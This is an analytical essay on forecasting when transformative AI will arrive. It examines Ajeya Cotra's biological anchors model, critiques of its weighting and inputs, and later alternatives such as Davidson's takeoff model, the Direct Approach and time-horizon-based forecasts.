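David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, reviewed a draft in April 2020 and questioned whether Cotra should average the anchors at all. He called her approach ecumenical because it gives some credence to frameworks that contradict one another. But he thought averaging discards the information that, in principle, they all measure the same thing. The usual Bayesian way to combine several uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their distributions point by point and rescale the result.

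If the measurements are bell curves, the product is a narrower bell curve. Its centre is an average of their centres, with the more precise measurements counting for more. Applied to the six anchors, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, this gives:

*centre = (28 + 31 + 33.5 + 34.5 + 38 + 41) / 6 ≈ 34.3*

*standard deviation = 3 / √6 ≈ 1.2.*

The requirement would then be about 2e34 FLOP, with a 95% chance of falling between roughly 1e32 and 5e36. The chance that 1e30 FLOP is enough would drop from 14% to about 0.02%. The product can also peak at a value where none of the original estimates peaks. With only the short-horizon and evolution anchors, it would peak at 1e36, five orders of magnitude from either median. Roodman himself noticed this odd property, and explained the peak as the least unlikely value given everything that is known.

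Readers who discussed the review replied that the anchors are rival accounts of what the first transformative model will be like. The short-horizon and long-horizon accounts can't both be true, and if the short-horizon account is right, the long-horizon figure is irrelevant. Multiplying makes sense when each estimate is evidence about the same quantity, as with readings from several thermometers in one room. Cotra defines a weight as the probability that one account is the right one, so averaging is correct.

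Roodman's broader point survives this reply. He wasn't mainly arguing for a mechanical calculation. He wanted forecasters to look for the least implausible way to reconcile the anchors, and he ended up preferring a single model with two levels of training. At the inner level, one network learns, as an animal does while it grows up. At the outer level, researchers try out different designs, as evolution did. The total is then

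*training requirement = number of designs tried × compute used to train each one.*

At 1e24 FLOP per design, trying one design gives the raw lifetime figure, and trying 1e17 designs gives the evolution anchor. Someone who finds both extremes implausible can then argue about how many designs researchers would have to try instead of assigning weights to separate hypotheses, which makes the disagreement clearer. But nobody knows how many it would take, so a careful forecaster would still need a distribution covering many orders of magnitude.

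### Fixed inputs

Hobbhahn objects that Cotra's model includes a great deal of uncertainty about how much compute is required, but uses single values for how fast computation gets cheaper and how fast algorithms improve. He argues that these rates should be distributions that change over time, and that fixing them makes the model's output overconfident. He kept the same simplification in his own version of the model, then widened his personal forecast to compensate.

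Cotra acknowledged that these inputs were uncertain. Hadshar quotes her as saying that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and that her hardware forecasts were the estimates "most likely to be knowably mistaken". Fixed values can also be wrong. In 2022, Hobbhahn assumed in his own model that hardware progress would slow down, but by the end of 2023 he had concluded that this was probably a mistake, because he had left out the number formats and specialised circuits that make AI chips faster.

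Using fixed halving times for prices and algorithms hardly changes the central probability for 2050. But it obscures how easily better information about chips or algorithms could change that probability, and it makes very early and very late dates look less likely than they should. Suppose each halving time could be anywhere from 2 to 3.5 years. Over the 25 years from 2025 to 2050, the fastest combination would produce about 1,700 times as much effective compute as the slowest. If the central case is 1e35 FLOP, the probability for 2050 ranges from just under 40% to just over 60%. Averaging over that range gives about 50%, roughly the same as with fixed halving times.

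### Does averaging hedge the error or hide it?

Mixing the anchors limits how badly a forecaster can do by favoring the wrong one. If the right anchor has a weight of w, the mixture gives the true requirement at least w times the probability that this anchor alone would have given it. Cotra put 5% on the lifetime anchor, so if that anchor is right, her forecast gives the true requirement at least one-twentieth of the probability that the lifetime anchor alone would have given it. A forecast based only on the long-horizon anchor could have given it far less.

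Averaging can't cancel an error that pushes all the anchors in the same direction. All six depend on the estimate that a nervous system performs about one operation per synapse per second, though Cotra includes uncertainty about this figure in every distribution. If the true figure is ten, the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors all rise tenfold, and the neural network anchors rise about 63-fold.

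The combined median can also be a date that hardly anyone should plan around. On the rough figures used above for 2050, developers could afford the short-horizon median in about 2036 and the long-horizon median in the 2060s. Someone convinced that predicting text teaches a model nearly everything it needs should therefore expect transformative AI in the 2030s, while someone convinced that models must practise tasks lasting a year should expect it decades later. The median of 2052 reflects Cotra's uncertainty about which of them is right, and quoting it alone hides what they disagree about.

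Readers can avoid this problem because Cotra published her spreadsheet and weights. Shah used the spreadsheet to make his own forecast. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful. As the title suggests, he values it more for setting limits on the date than for finding the exact year, so the spread of the mixture matters more to him than its median.

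The weights should also change as evidence comes in. Cotra adjusted them for past training runs, and later results should change them by the same rule. Suppose researchers observe something three times as likely if the short-horizon anchor is right as under any of the alternatives. The weight on that anchor should then rise from 20% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or about 43%. To make this update, forecasters have to say in advance what each anchor predicts about models that are not yet transformative. Cotra's comparisons with bees and mice are a start, but they are too loose to show how much a given result should change the weights.

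## How other forecasters weight or replace the anchors

Cotra revised her own forecast in August 2022, two years after finishing most of the work on her report. She moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. In terms of odds, this is a factor of three:

*(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3.*

So she judged what she had learned since 2020 to be about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Other forecasters have moved further from the original weights. Some no longer use biology to estimate the training requirement, and some no longer state it in FLOP.

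### Cotra's 2022 revision

Her main reason was that transformative AI might need less ability than she had assumed. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost any remote job, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then learn to do the rest. In her simplified example, people need ten more years to work out how to train an AI scientist, but only one if they first get AI developers that make the field ten times faster.

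This change favours the short-horizon anchor. Her best argument for long horizons had been that a transformative model must learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, and that only very long training tasks could teach this ability. By 2022 she had still seen little evidence that it could be taught without a lot of compute, but she had come to think that the first transformative models probably wouldn't need it. They could have their effect by speeding up AI research, much of which is programming. Developers have huge amounts of code to train models on, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting that led to it. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them.

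She also added a hypothesis, which she calls GPT-N, that scaling language models up to roughly the size of a brain will be enough. The effective horizon is then about one subjective second, compared with 32 seconds for the short-horizon anchor. Dividing that anchor's median of 1e31 FLOP by 32 gives about 3e29 FLOP. The hypothesis allows for further training of other kinds after the model learns to predict text, as long as it takes far less compute.

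Her other reasons had more to do with when developers could afford the compute. A dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had estimated, because newer chips were about 2.5 times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid about 2.5 times less than the rental price, and developers were getting 1.5 times as much out of each chip. She also expected profitable AI products to attract more research spending, and early AI systems to speed up the research. The Chinchilla result had the opposite effect, because it meant a brain-sized model would need more data than she had thought.

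One objection to the lower bar is that compute, rather than researchers' time, may limit AI research. Some of the fast progress that had impressed Cotra came from applying fairly simple methods with a lot of compute. If compute is the bottleneck, replacing the researchers won't make the field ten times faster.

Readers also questioned the shape of her new forecast:

| By | Cotra's probability in 2022 | Average added per year since the previous date |
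|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | |
| 2030 | 15% | 1.25 points |
| 2036 | 35% | 3.3 points |
| 2040 | 50% | 3.75 points |
| 2050 | 60% | 1 point |

The dip between 2026 and 2030 is hard to justify, and one reader suggested moving the 10% to 2027 or 2028. Cotra defended the slowdown after 2040 by arguing that spending on training was growing quickly because it had started low, and couldn't keep growing at that rate for decades. If the boom ended without producing transformative AI, each later year would add less compute and therefore less probability. This is a good reason to expect a slowdown at some point, but it doesn't explain why the slowdown would come in 2040.

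Cotra has since moved her dates earlier again. In a later online discussion, she compared her forecast with another researcher's, and a reader calculated from the comparison that she gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model had given about 5% and 10% for those dates. The two forecasts aren't strictly comparable, because the later one concerns a substantially weaker milestone than transformative AI, and the model predicted only when the compute would be affordable. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a current debate that ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and says the later dates come mostly from people who expect today's methods to fail.

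### Kokotajlo's lower requirement

Kokotajlo thinks the distribution of training requirements is the most important input to Cotra's model and the most subjective. He says that if he replaces it with one he finds reasonable and changes nothing else, the median date becomes roughly 2030. A more extreme distribution than hers could push the date arbitrarily far into the future.

In 2021, when he wrote a story about how the next five years might go, his median estimate of the compute required was 3e29 FLOP. This is more than five orders of magnitude below the median of Cotra's mixture, and about 600 times the largest training runs of 2025, without adjusting for better algorithms. It also matches the figure for GPT-N above.

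*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, his thought experiment about having a trillion times more compute, provides part of his case. In it, he gave an 80% chance that 1e35 FLOP would be enough. He doesn't expect anyone to have that much soon, but he argues that someone who raises this probability from Cotra's 50% to 80% should usually raise the probability of smaller requirements too. He calculates that if all the probabilities below 1e35 rise in proportion, the median date falls in the late 2030s. In the spread-out version of Cotra's mixture, the same change lowers the median requirement from 1e35 to about 4e32 FLOP.

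Kokotajlo's argument depends on the assumption of proportional growth. As he acknowledges, someone could instead put all the extra probability just below 1e35, which would leave the chance of transformative AI in the next few years unchanged. Even proportional growth doesn't produce his 2030 date, because in the same version of the mixture it gives only a 19% chance that 3e29 FLOP is enough. A median of 3e29 would require roughly an even split between the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, with no weight on the others. His early date therefore depends less on the 80% than on his view that the requirement is probably within a few orders of magnitude of current training runs.

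### A tournament that left out the requirement

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) shows how much inputs other than the training requirement can matter. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, including 80 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. They answered questions about chip prices, training spending and algorithmic efficiency, but none about the training requirement. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model and keeps her distribution of training requirements.

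| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8e18 in 2025 (revised in 2022) | 7e17 in 2024 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for spending on it to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

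With the superforecasters' answers, the probability that the compute is affordable by 2050 falls from about 46% to 20%, and the median date moves from 2050 to around 2090. The median is about 2065 with their most aggressive answers and after 2100 with their most conservative ones.

Spending makes the biggest difference. If it starts at $35 million and doubles every 8.4 years, the largest training run of 2050 would cost about $300 million, less than Cotra expected developers to spend in 2025. Hadshar notes that many forecasters started from current training costs and added a modest increase, while Cotra asked how much a company would pay for a transformative model. By 2023, training costs had passed the superforecasters' figure for 2024.

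Some of the other differences come from how the tournament worded its questions. It asked for the retail price of a chip, but large companies pay less. The question about algorithms covered only image classification, where progress is probably easier than for transformative AI. The answers also went no further than 2030.

Kokotajlo sees the exercise as good practice for the more important question of how much compute is required. Hadshar replied that the other inputs still matter a great deal to anyone who accepts Cotra's distribution, since they move that person's median by 40 years. They matter less if the requirement is low. If it is 3e29 FLOP and all the rates in the table hold, developers could afford it in about 2029 on Cotra's inputs and about 2035 on the superforecasters', a difference of only six years.

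With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, the median superforecaster gave 3.75%. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. That is easier to reach than Cotra's tenfold acceleration, so the definition can't explain the gap. The superforecasters must have rejected some part of the model, perhaps the training requirement or the assumption that transformative AI follows once somebody can pay for it. Their answers were also inconsistent, since they gave only a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, which is lower than their figure for 2070.

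### Davidson: partial automation comes first

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, takes his distribution of training requirements almost unchanged from Cotra. He mainly asks how long it will take to get from AI that can do 20% of the world's cognitive work to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do all of it. Cognitive work means anything a person could do remotely or does with their brain, and he weights each task by its economic value in 2020. Because AGI is a higher bar than transformative AI, he raises every requirement tenfold. His median is 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

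He estimates that AI able to do 20% of the work needs 1e32 FLOP, or 10,000 times less. He considers anything from ten times less to 100 million times less possible, and supports his estimate with several rough comparisons:

- Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as training its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might separate 20% from 100%, which gives a ratio of about 100,000.
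- Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about five extra IQ points. If the pattern held much further, which he admits is a heroic assumption, a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points. A model ten times larger takes about 100 times as much compute to train, so the ratio might be only 100.
- Companies may find it hard to automate part of a job without reorganising the rest. AI that is useful enough to do 20% of the work might then be almost good enough to do all of it, which makes the ratio smaller.
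- Perhaps training tasks of ten seconds are enough for 20% of the work, but the rest requires tasks that last a month. The ratio would then be more than 100,000.

Horizon length, which Cotra is uncertain about, affects when transformative AI arrives in both her forecast and Davidson's. In Davidson's, it also affects how long partly automated research has to speed up progress before then.

In Davidson's model, AI that does a share x of the tasks in a field multiplies the field's output by at least 1 / (1 − x), because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. Output can grow further if there are many more AI workers than people, but the tasks still done by people limit the gain. With his preferred value for the strength of this bottleneck, the maximum multiplier is 1 / (1 − x)³. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating three-quarters multiplies it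 by 4 to 64. He applies this model to research on chips and algorithms as well as to the wider economy.

The effects reinforce one another. Once AI can do some research tasks, chips and algorithms improve faster, so the next training run uses more effective compute and can automate more tasks. Economic growth also gives developers more to spend. In Davidson's simulations, these effects make the step from automating 20% of tasks to automating 100% about 2.5 times faster. With his best guess for each input, that step takes around five years.

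This is why the full requirement matters less than it does in Cotra's forecast. Developers don't have to reach 1e36 FLOP at the speed of human research alone. They have to reach the point where AI speeds up research substantially, and from there progress accelerates. Davidson compares the two models at three requirements:

| Training requirement for AGI (FLOP) | Requirement for 20% of tasks (FLOP) | Date in Cotra's model | Date in Davidson's model |
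|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 | 1e30 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 1e36 | 1e32 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 1e39 | 1e33 | 2062 | 2050 |

When the compute requirement for AGI rises a millionfold, from 1e33 to 1e39, Cotra's date moves 19 years later and Davidson's moves 12. The comparison depends on Davidson's assumption that the gap between partial and full automation is wider when AGI requires more compute. In the table, the requirement for automating 20% of tasks rises only a thousandfold. If it also rose a millionfold, research would speed up later and Davidson's date would move further.

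The compute requirement still matters. Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs and got a median of 2043 for full automation, ten years earlier than the corresponding date from Cotra's model. When he replaced the distribution of requirements with one whose median is about 1e31, the date became ten years earlier still, 2033. The requirement also affected the time from 20% to 100% automation more than any other input did.

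Davidson also considers letting a trained model think for longer. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. By the time developers could train a model with 1e36 FLOP, they would have enough compute to run about ten trillion copies of it. Davidson therefore suggests that a training run 10 to 1,000 times smaller might be enough for full automation if each copy used more compute while working. Including this effect makes his best-guess date about five years earlier.

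The model leaves out delays in deploying AI and doesn't treat data as a separate input that could run short. It does account for limited computing power slowing experiments, which partly answers the objection to Cotra's lower bar. But nobody has measured how severe that limit becomes when AI does most of the research, and Davidson calls some of his estimates of these bottlenecks wild guesses.

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a discussion from late 2025, one participant argues that the dates in Cotra's report were too late mainly because it left out AI's effect on research before transformative AI. The participant also considers compute-based forecasting a flawed way to predict AI timelines, but better than the others people have tried. This view leaves Cotra's compute requirement roughly intact and attributes the error to the forecast of how soon it would be met, while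 Kokotajlo thinks the requirement itself was too high.

### The Direct Approach: a requirement without biology

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed estimating the requirement without using the brain, the genome or evolution. They objected that Cotra's method has many adjustable parts and leaves a very wide range of possible requirements. Their Direct Approach uses scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model's performance improves with size and data. It estimates how much compute it would take to train a model whose writing nobody could distinguish from a person's over a text as long as the work requires.

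A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss measures how surprised it is, on average, by the token that actually comes next. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because people don't write predictably. The scaling law measured by the Chinchilla researchers is

*loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28,*

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that no model can remove. The rest is the excess loss, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow.

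The excess loss also measures how easy the model is to detect. Imagine a perfect judge who knows exactly how likely people and the model are to write any given text. With each token of human text, the judge's evidence that a person wrote it grows by the excess loss on average. The evidence adds up, so over k tokens it comes to k times the excess loss. From there the calculation has three steps:

1. Decide how sure the judge must be. Going from even odds to 90% confidence takes evidence of ln(9), or about 2.2.
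2. Choose a length. The model can pass for a person over k tokens if its excess loss is below about 2.2 / k.
3. Use the scaling law to find the cheapest training run that gets the excess loss that low. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, and with the best balance between size and data, the excess loss is about 1,070 / FLOP^0.154.

For a paper of 10,000 tokens, the excess loss has to be 0.00022, which takes about 4e43 FLOP. This is more than the evolution anchor, but it assumes a perfect judge. Real readers miss most of the statistical evidence in a text. If they need 50 times as many tokens as a perfect judge to notice the difference, an excess loss of 0.011 will do. The 50 is only an example, but it has an enormous effect:

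| Length of text | Perfect judge | Judge who needs 50 times as much text |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1e37 FLOP | 1e26 FLOP |
| 10,000 tokens | 4e43 FLOP | 3e32 FLOP |

The result is an upper bound because a model that can pass for a person can do the work, but a model might be able to do the work without passing. If a model's research papers were worse than those of human researchers, a good judge could identify them by their mistakes, so a model that passes must write papers that are about as good. But a model could do excellent research and still fail the test because of its punctuation or favourite phrases. Training a model to do the work well, without imitating people in every detail, might take much less compute.

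The bound could be wrong for several reasons. Papers don't record all the work behind them, as Cotra pointed out about biology, so a model could write a convincing paper without being able to do the experiments. The scaling law also has to hold far beyond the models researchers used to measure it. Finally, the bound depends on there being enough training data. The 3e32 FLOP training run in the table would need about 2e17 tokens, or 600,000 times as much text as GPT-3 trained on.

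The Direct Approach doesn't need an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, but someone still has to choose how long a text the model must produce without it being distinguishable from human writing. This choice raises the same kind of problem as Cotra's horizon length, but it affects the result more. With these constants, a text ten times as long takes about three million times as much compute, whereas a horizon ten times as long in Cotra's formula takes ten times as much. If one person thinks a few pages would be enough for transformative work and another thinks it takes a whole book, their compute estimates will differ by more orders of magnitude than most of the anchors do.

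Epoch AI combined this requirement with projections of investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress in an interactive model that gives a probability for each year. Users can change all four parts. Epoch AI presents the output as an illustration of what a well-informed extrapolation might predict.

### A requirement in hours of work

The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo now works, forecasts an earlier milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The project's model first set the requirement as a time horizon on METR's measure. Forecasters chose how long a programming task AI must complete 80% of the time, and the model extended METR's trend to that length. The model still uses effective compute to describe progress toward the milestone, but it no longer depends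 on a biological estimate of how much is required.

Forecasters have to set the required time horizon by judgement. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) reported cutting his median for it from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Over the same three months, he shortened his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to four, mainly because of new measurements. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

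Forecasters don't agree on how long the horizon must be. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) considers it unlikely that AI will complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. It predicts that even if AI does reach that level, it probably won't fully automate AI research by then. On this view, a one-month horizon is not enough by itself, but the forecast doesn't depend on any particular length being enough.

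If horizons keep doubling every four months, these differences have a fairly small effect. A three-year horizon is 36 times as long as a one-month horizon, or just over five doublings, so requiring the longer one delays the date by 21 months. A 36-fold disagreement about FLOP would move Cotra's dates by around four or five years, because she expected effective compute to grow much more slowly than that.

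But the trend may not be steady. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

*4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.*

In this case AI reaches any finite horizon within 40 months. If every doubling takes four months, it never reaches an unlimited horizon. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that forecasters disagree strongly about which pattern to expect. It also acknowledges that it isn't clear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, so what AI must be able to do remains uncertain.

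For this reason, the project added two other ways to set the requirement in its next update, later in 2026. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters prefer, uses coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes the software engineers at AI companies. In a simplified version, the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder:

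*log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months.*

The endpoint matters less here than it does with time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, as the project's full model does, adds only about three and a half months. The current speedup is harder to estimate. An experiment by METR found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 estimated a speedup of about 4 on average. The same calculation gives 44 months if today's speedup is 1.04 and 13 months if it is 4.

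Time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, which he took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. This agreement is weaker evidence because the three methods are not independent. He chose the inputs for all of them, and the project admits that its forecasters may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing beliefs. The project's forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down.

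## Can biological anchors tell us anything about dates?

Cotra's weights matter only if the anchors carry some information about the training requirement. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that they carry almost none. He wrote the essay as a dialogue with imagined versions of earlier forecasters and of Open Philanthropy. The argument runs roughly as follows:

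1. The date of AGI depends on how much computation is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first, but they can't measure the second well and know almost nothing about the third.
2. Brains, evolution and AI systems use computation in very different ways. A count of the operations in a brain or in natural selection therefore doesn't tell us how many engineers will need.
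3. Averaging several such counts doesn't help, because each answers the wrong question.
4. Forecasters should therefore discard the whole calculation. Widening its error bars would still leave them with a meaningless centre.

He illustrates the first premise with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if we knew the law was true, we couldn't work out when the danger would arrive, because we don't know the minimum today. He thinks a forecaster who knows how fast computation is getting cheaper, but not how much of it AGI needs, is in the same position.

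### Why count operations and not watts?

For the second premise, Yudkowsky points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody would conclude that AGI should arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows brains and chips use energy differently. He thinks comparing operations seems more reasonable only because we know less about how a brain uses them.

Karnofsky's reply appears in *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of the dispute by the blogger Scott Alexander. Karnofsky says he would take an energy forecast seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if it had shown insect-like abilities while using about as much power as an insect, and if no better measure existed. He thinks computation roughly meets these conditions but energy doesn't.

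This is a good answer to the comparison with watts, since steady improvement with compute shows that compute is worth tracking. But the anchors also depend on a model becoming transformative at around the brain's level of compute, which steady improvement doesn't show. The main evidence for that is Cotra's loose comparison of existing models with bees and mice.

Yudkowsky also argues that the brain must use more computation than general intelligence requires. A neuron fires at most about 200 times per second, so the brain has to do many things in parallel that a chip could do in sequence with less computation. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires for its computation. The argument about sequential computation is sound in principle, but the energy figure is weaker evidence, because a machine can waste energy on every operation and still run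 an algorithm that needs few operations. Karnofsky wouldn't bet on AGI software more than 100 times as efficient as the brain in the coming decades, whatever may be possible in theory.

### What went wrong with Moravec's forecast

Yudkowsky's main historical case is Hans Moravec. By Yudkowsky's account, Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* used the retina to estimate that the brain performs 1e13 operations per second. It projected that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010, and that strong AI would arrive at around the same time. Supercomputers got there in 2008, but strong AI didn't follow. (In the dialogue, Moravec also defends a range of 2000 to 2020, but that conversation is fictional.)

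Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed can't explain the failure. Carlsmith's central figure is 100 times higher, but at the pace of hardware progress assumed in the dialogue, that would delay the date by only about seven years. Moravec also left out training, an omission Cotra corrects. But running a computer at 1e13 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, one human lifetime by Cotra's count, takes only 1e22 FLOP, a tenth of what AlphaStar's training used in 2019.

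Nobody knew how to make a machine learn as well as a person does, which fits Yudkowsky's view that knowledge was what was missing. Cotra's neural network anchors try to measure that ignorance by estimating how much extra data the methods of 2020 would need. Yudkowsky had heard a similar correction in about 2006, when someone on the internet replaced Moravec's figure with the computation used by evolution, estimated at roughly 1e43 operations, and concluded that AGI was far off. He thinks each new forecaster fixes the last one's number and keeps the underlying mistake.

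Karnofsky judges Moravec more kindly, because most people in 1988 would have said that human-level AI was nowhere in sight. If it arrives within a few decades of 2010, Moravec will have been closer than they were. But we can't use this as evidence for biological forecasts until we know when human-level AI arrives. If it arrives in 2040, Moravec's 22-year forecast, which pointed to 2010, will have been 30 years too early.

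Yudkowsky also cites Platt's law, a half-serious generalisation that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 median of about 2050 matches it, but the law fits other forecasts only loosely. Moravec's date was 22 years ahead, and so was Ray Kurzweil's date for a $1,000 computer that matched the brain. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to past forecasts, and it predicted a gap of more than 30 years for a forecast made in 2020. When he dropped forecasts for dates after 2100, the median gap was 25 years. Forecasters may well drift towards dates that sound reasonable, and Cotra's weights left her room to do so, but we can't tell from the pattern which of her inputs is wrong.

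Alexander tried giving the lifetime anchor more weight and the genome anchor none, cutting the spending limit tenfold, and assuming that algorithms improve faster and chips more slowly. Together, these changes moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065. Some made the date earlier and others made it later, so the small total shift doesn't show that each input matters little.

### Does a bound give a date?

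Karnofsky grants on his blog, Cold Takes, that the model assumes developers will produce transformative AI by brute-force trial and error, and he thinks they almost certainly won't. He values the calculation as a bound because it shows when even this wasteful method would become affordable.

We can write the logic of a bound as:

*P(transformative AI by year t) ≥ P(the brute-force method works and somebody can afford it by year t).*

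If a method that needs less compute appears first, the true probability is higher than the right-hand side. Cotra makes the same argument in her report, so Yudkowsky is wrong to suggest that her forecast depends on today's training methods being the ones that succeed.

Yudkowsky replies that the method might not work with any amount of compute. In 2021 he suspected that a network built like GPT-3 and enlarged to the size of a brain would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4, though later models have gone further with help from new kinds of training. Cotra gives a 10% chance that all her anchors are too low, and her model gives about a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Someone who saw a further 50% chance that a lack of data or suitable training environments would block the method would get a lower limit of 39%. That limit alone would not put their median date in this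 century.

Karnofsky uses the report, together with informal judgement, to reach these probabilities:

| By | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

The bound supports the lower ends of the ranges for 2060 and 2100. Cotra projects that developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on very demanding tasks by 2060, and to run as many operations as evolution used by 2100. Anyone who gives transformative AI a low probability by 2100 therefore has to explain why that much computation and 80 years of research wouldn't be enough.

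But a bound of this kind can't support the upper limit of 50% for 2036, because it shows when an expensive method becomes affordable, not whether somebody will find a cheaper one first. Karnofsky bases that limit partly on a separate judgement that there is no particular reason to expect a completely different approach within 15 years. Yudkowsky disagrees with this kind of judgement.

A median has the same problem. Someone who wanted a cautious bound would use a method they were fairly confident in, such as the long-horizon anchor, which Cotra gives an 80% chance of being enough. On the rough projections used earlier, the median compute estimate for that anchor becomes affordable in the 2060s. The median of the full mixture is earlier, at 2052, because Cotra also gives weight to methods that need less compute. In doing so, she moves from an argument about the latest plausible date to an estimate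 of the most likely period, which requires evidence about how much compute the first successful method will need.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* shares Hobbhahn's objection to fixed growth rates and argues that once those rates are treated as uncertain too, the model might do little to narrow anyone's existing uncertainty about the date.

Yudkowsky rejects the idea that being less confident is a reason to move towards 2050. A forecast so wide that its median is 50,000 years away would look very humble, but it would imply about 99% confidence that nobody will build AGI in the next thousand years. Being unsure doesn't by itself favour later dates, so forecasters who distrust their own view still need a reason to fall back on Cotra's median.

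### How much depends on hardware prices

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a narrower objection from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who argued that Cotra's elaborate model rests mainly on the assumption that Moore's law continues and computation keeps getting cheaper as chips improve. If it gets cheap enough, developers can eventually afford any of the anchors, even a simulation of evolution, and the biology would contribute little to the conclusion.

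Alexander never fully understood this objection. He replies that continued hardware progress is one of many background assumptions, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth, and that given those assumptions, the model is still useful for calculating when the necessary compute becomes affordable. He adds that AGI seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption may not matter much.

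The meteor comparison is too generous to the model. A meteor is very unlikely, and its absence doesn't determine when AI arrives, whereas the rate at which prices fall directly affects the date and could plausibly slow down. We can estimate how much it matters by returning to the rough calculation for 2050 and holding one input still at a time:

| Input held still | Chance that the compute is affordable by 2050 |
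|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Price of computation, at its 2020 level | 25% |
| Algorithms, at their 2020 level | 29% |
| Spending, at $1 billion per training run | 31% |

Cheaper hardware accounts for about half of the probability, which partly supports nostalgebraist. But holding either of the other inputs constant lowers the probability almost as much, so the model isn't only a restatement of Moore's law. His own figures for 2100 also support this, since the model still gave a 34% chance with no further hardware improvement, compared with 78% on Cotra's assumptions.

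Alexander agrees with nostalgebraist's more general point that a complicated model can depend heavily on one or two poorly supported inputs. Nostalgebraist's other example was the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra had estimated mainly from one study of image classifiers. Yudkowsky attacks the same input for a different reason.

### Can a halving time describe a new idea?

Cotra's model assumes that better algorithms halve the compute needed for training every two to three years. Yudkowsky applies this rate to the 15 years before his 2021 essay, over which it would have made algorithms about 50 times more efficient. If so, the methods of 2006 could match any AI result of 2021 with about 50 times the compute. He finds this absurd, because researchers in 2006 could barely train a network with more than a few layers, and a larger computer wouldn't have fixed that.

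Paul Christiano's figures for chess help explain the disagreement. Modern chess software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computing power the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of 1,000. By this measure, hardware mattered much more than software. But software looks far more important for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs can't reach it however much compute they get.

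A halving time measured on an old task therefore underestimates how much new methods contribute to new abilities. Mark Xu, another participant in the discussion, suggests that each method has a range within which extra compute helps, and that a new method is valuable partly because its range extends further.

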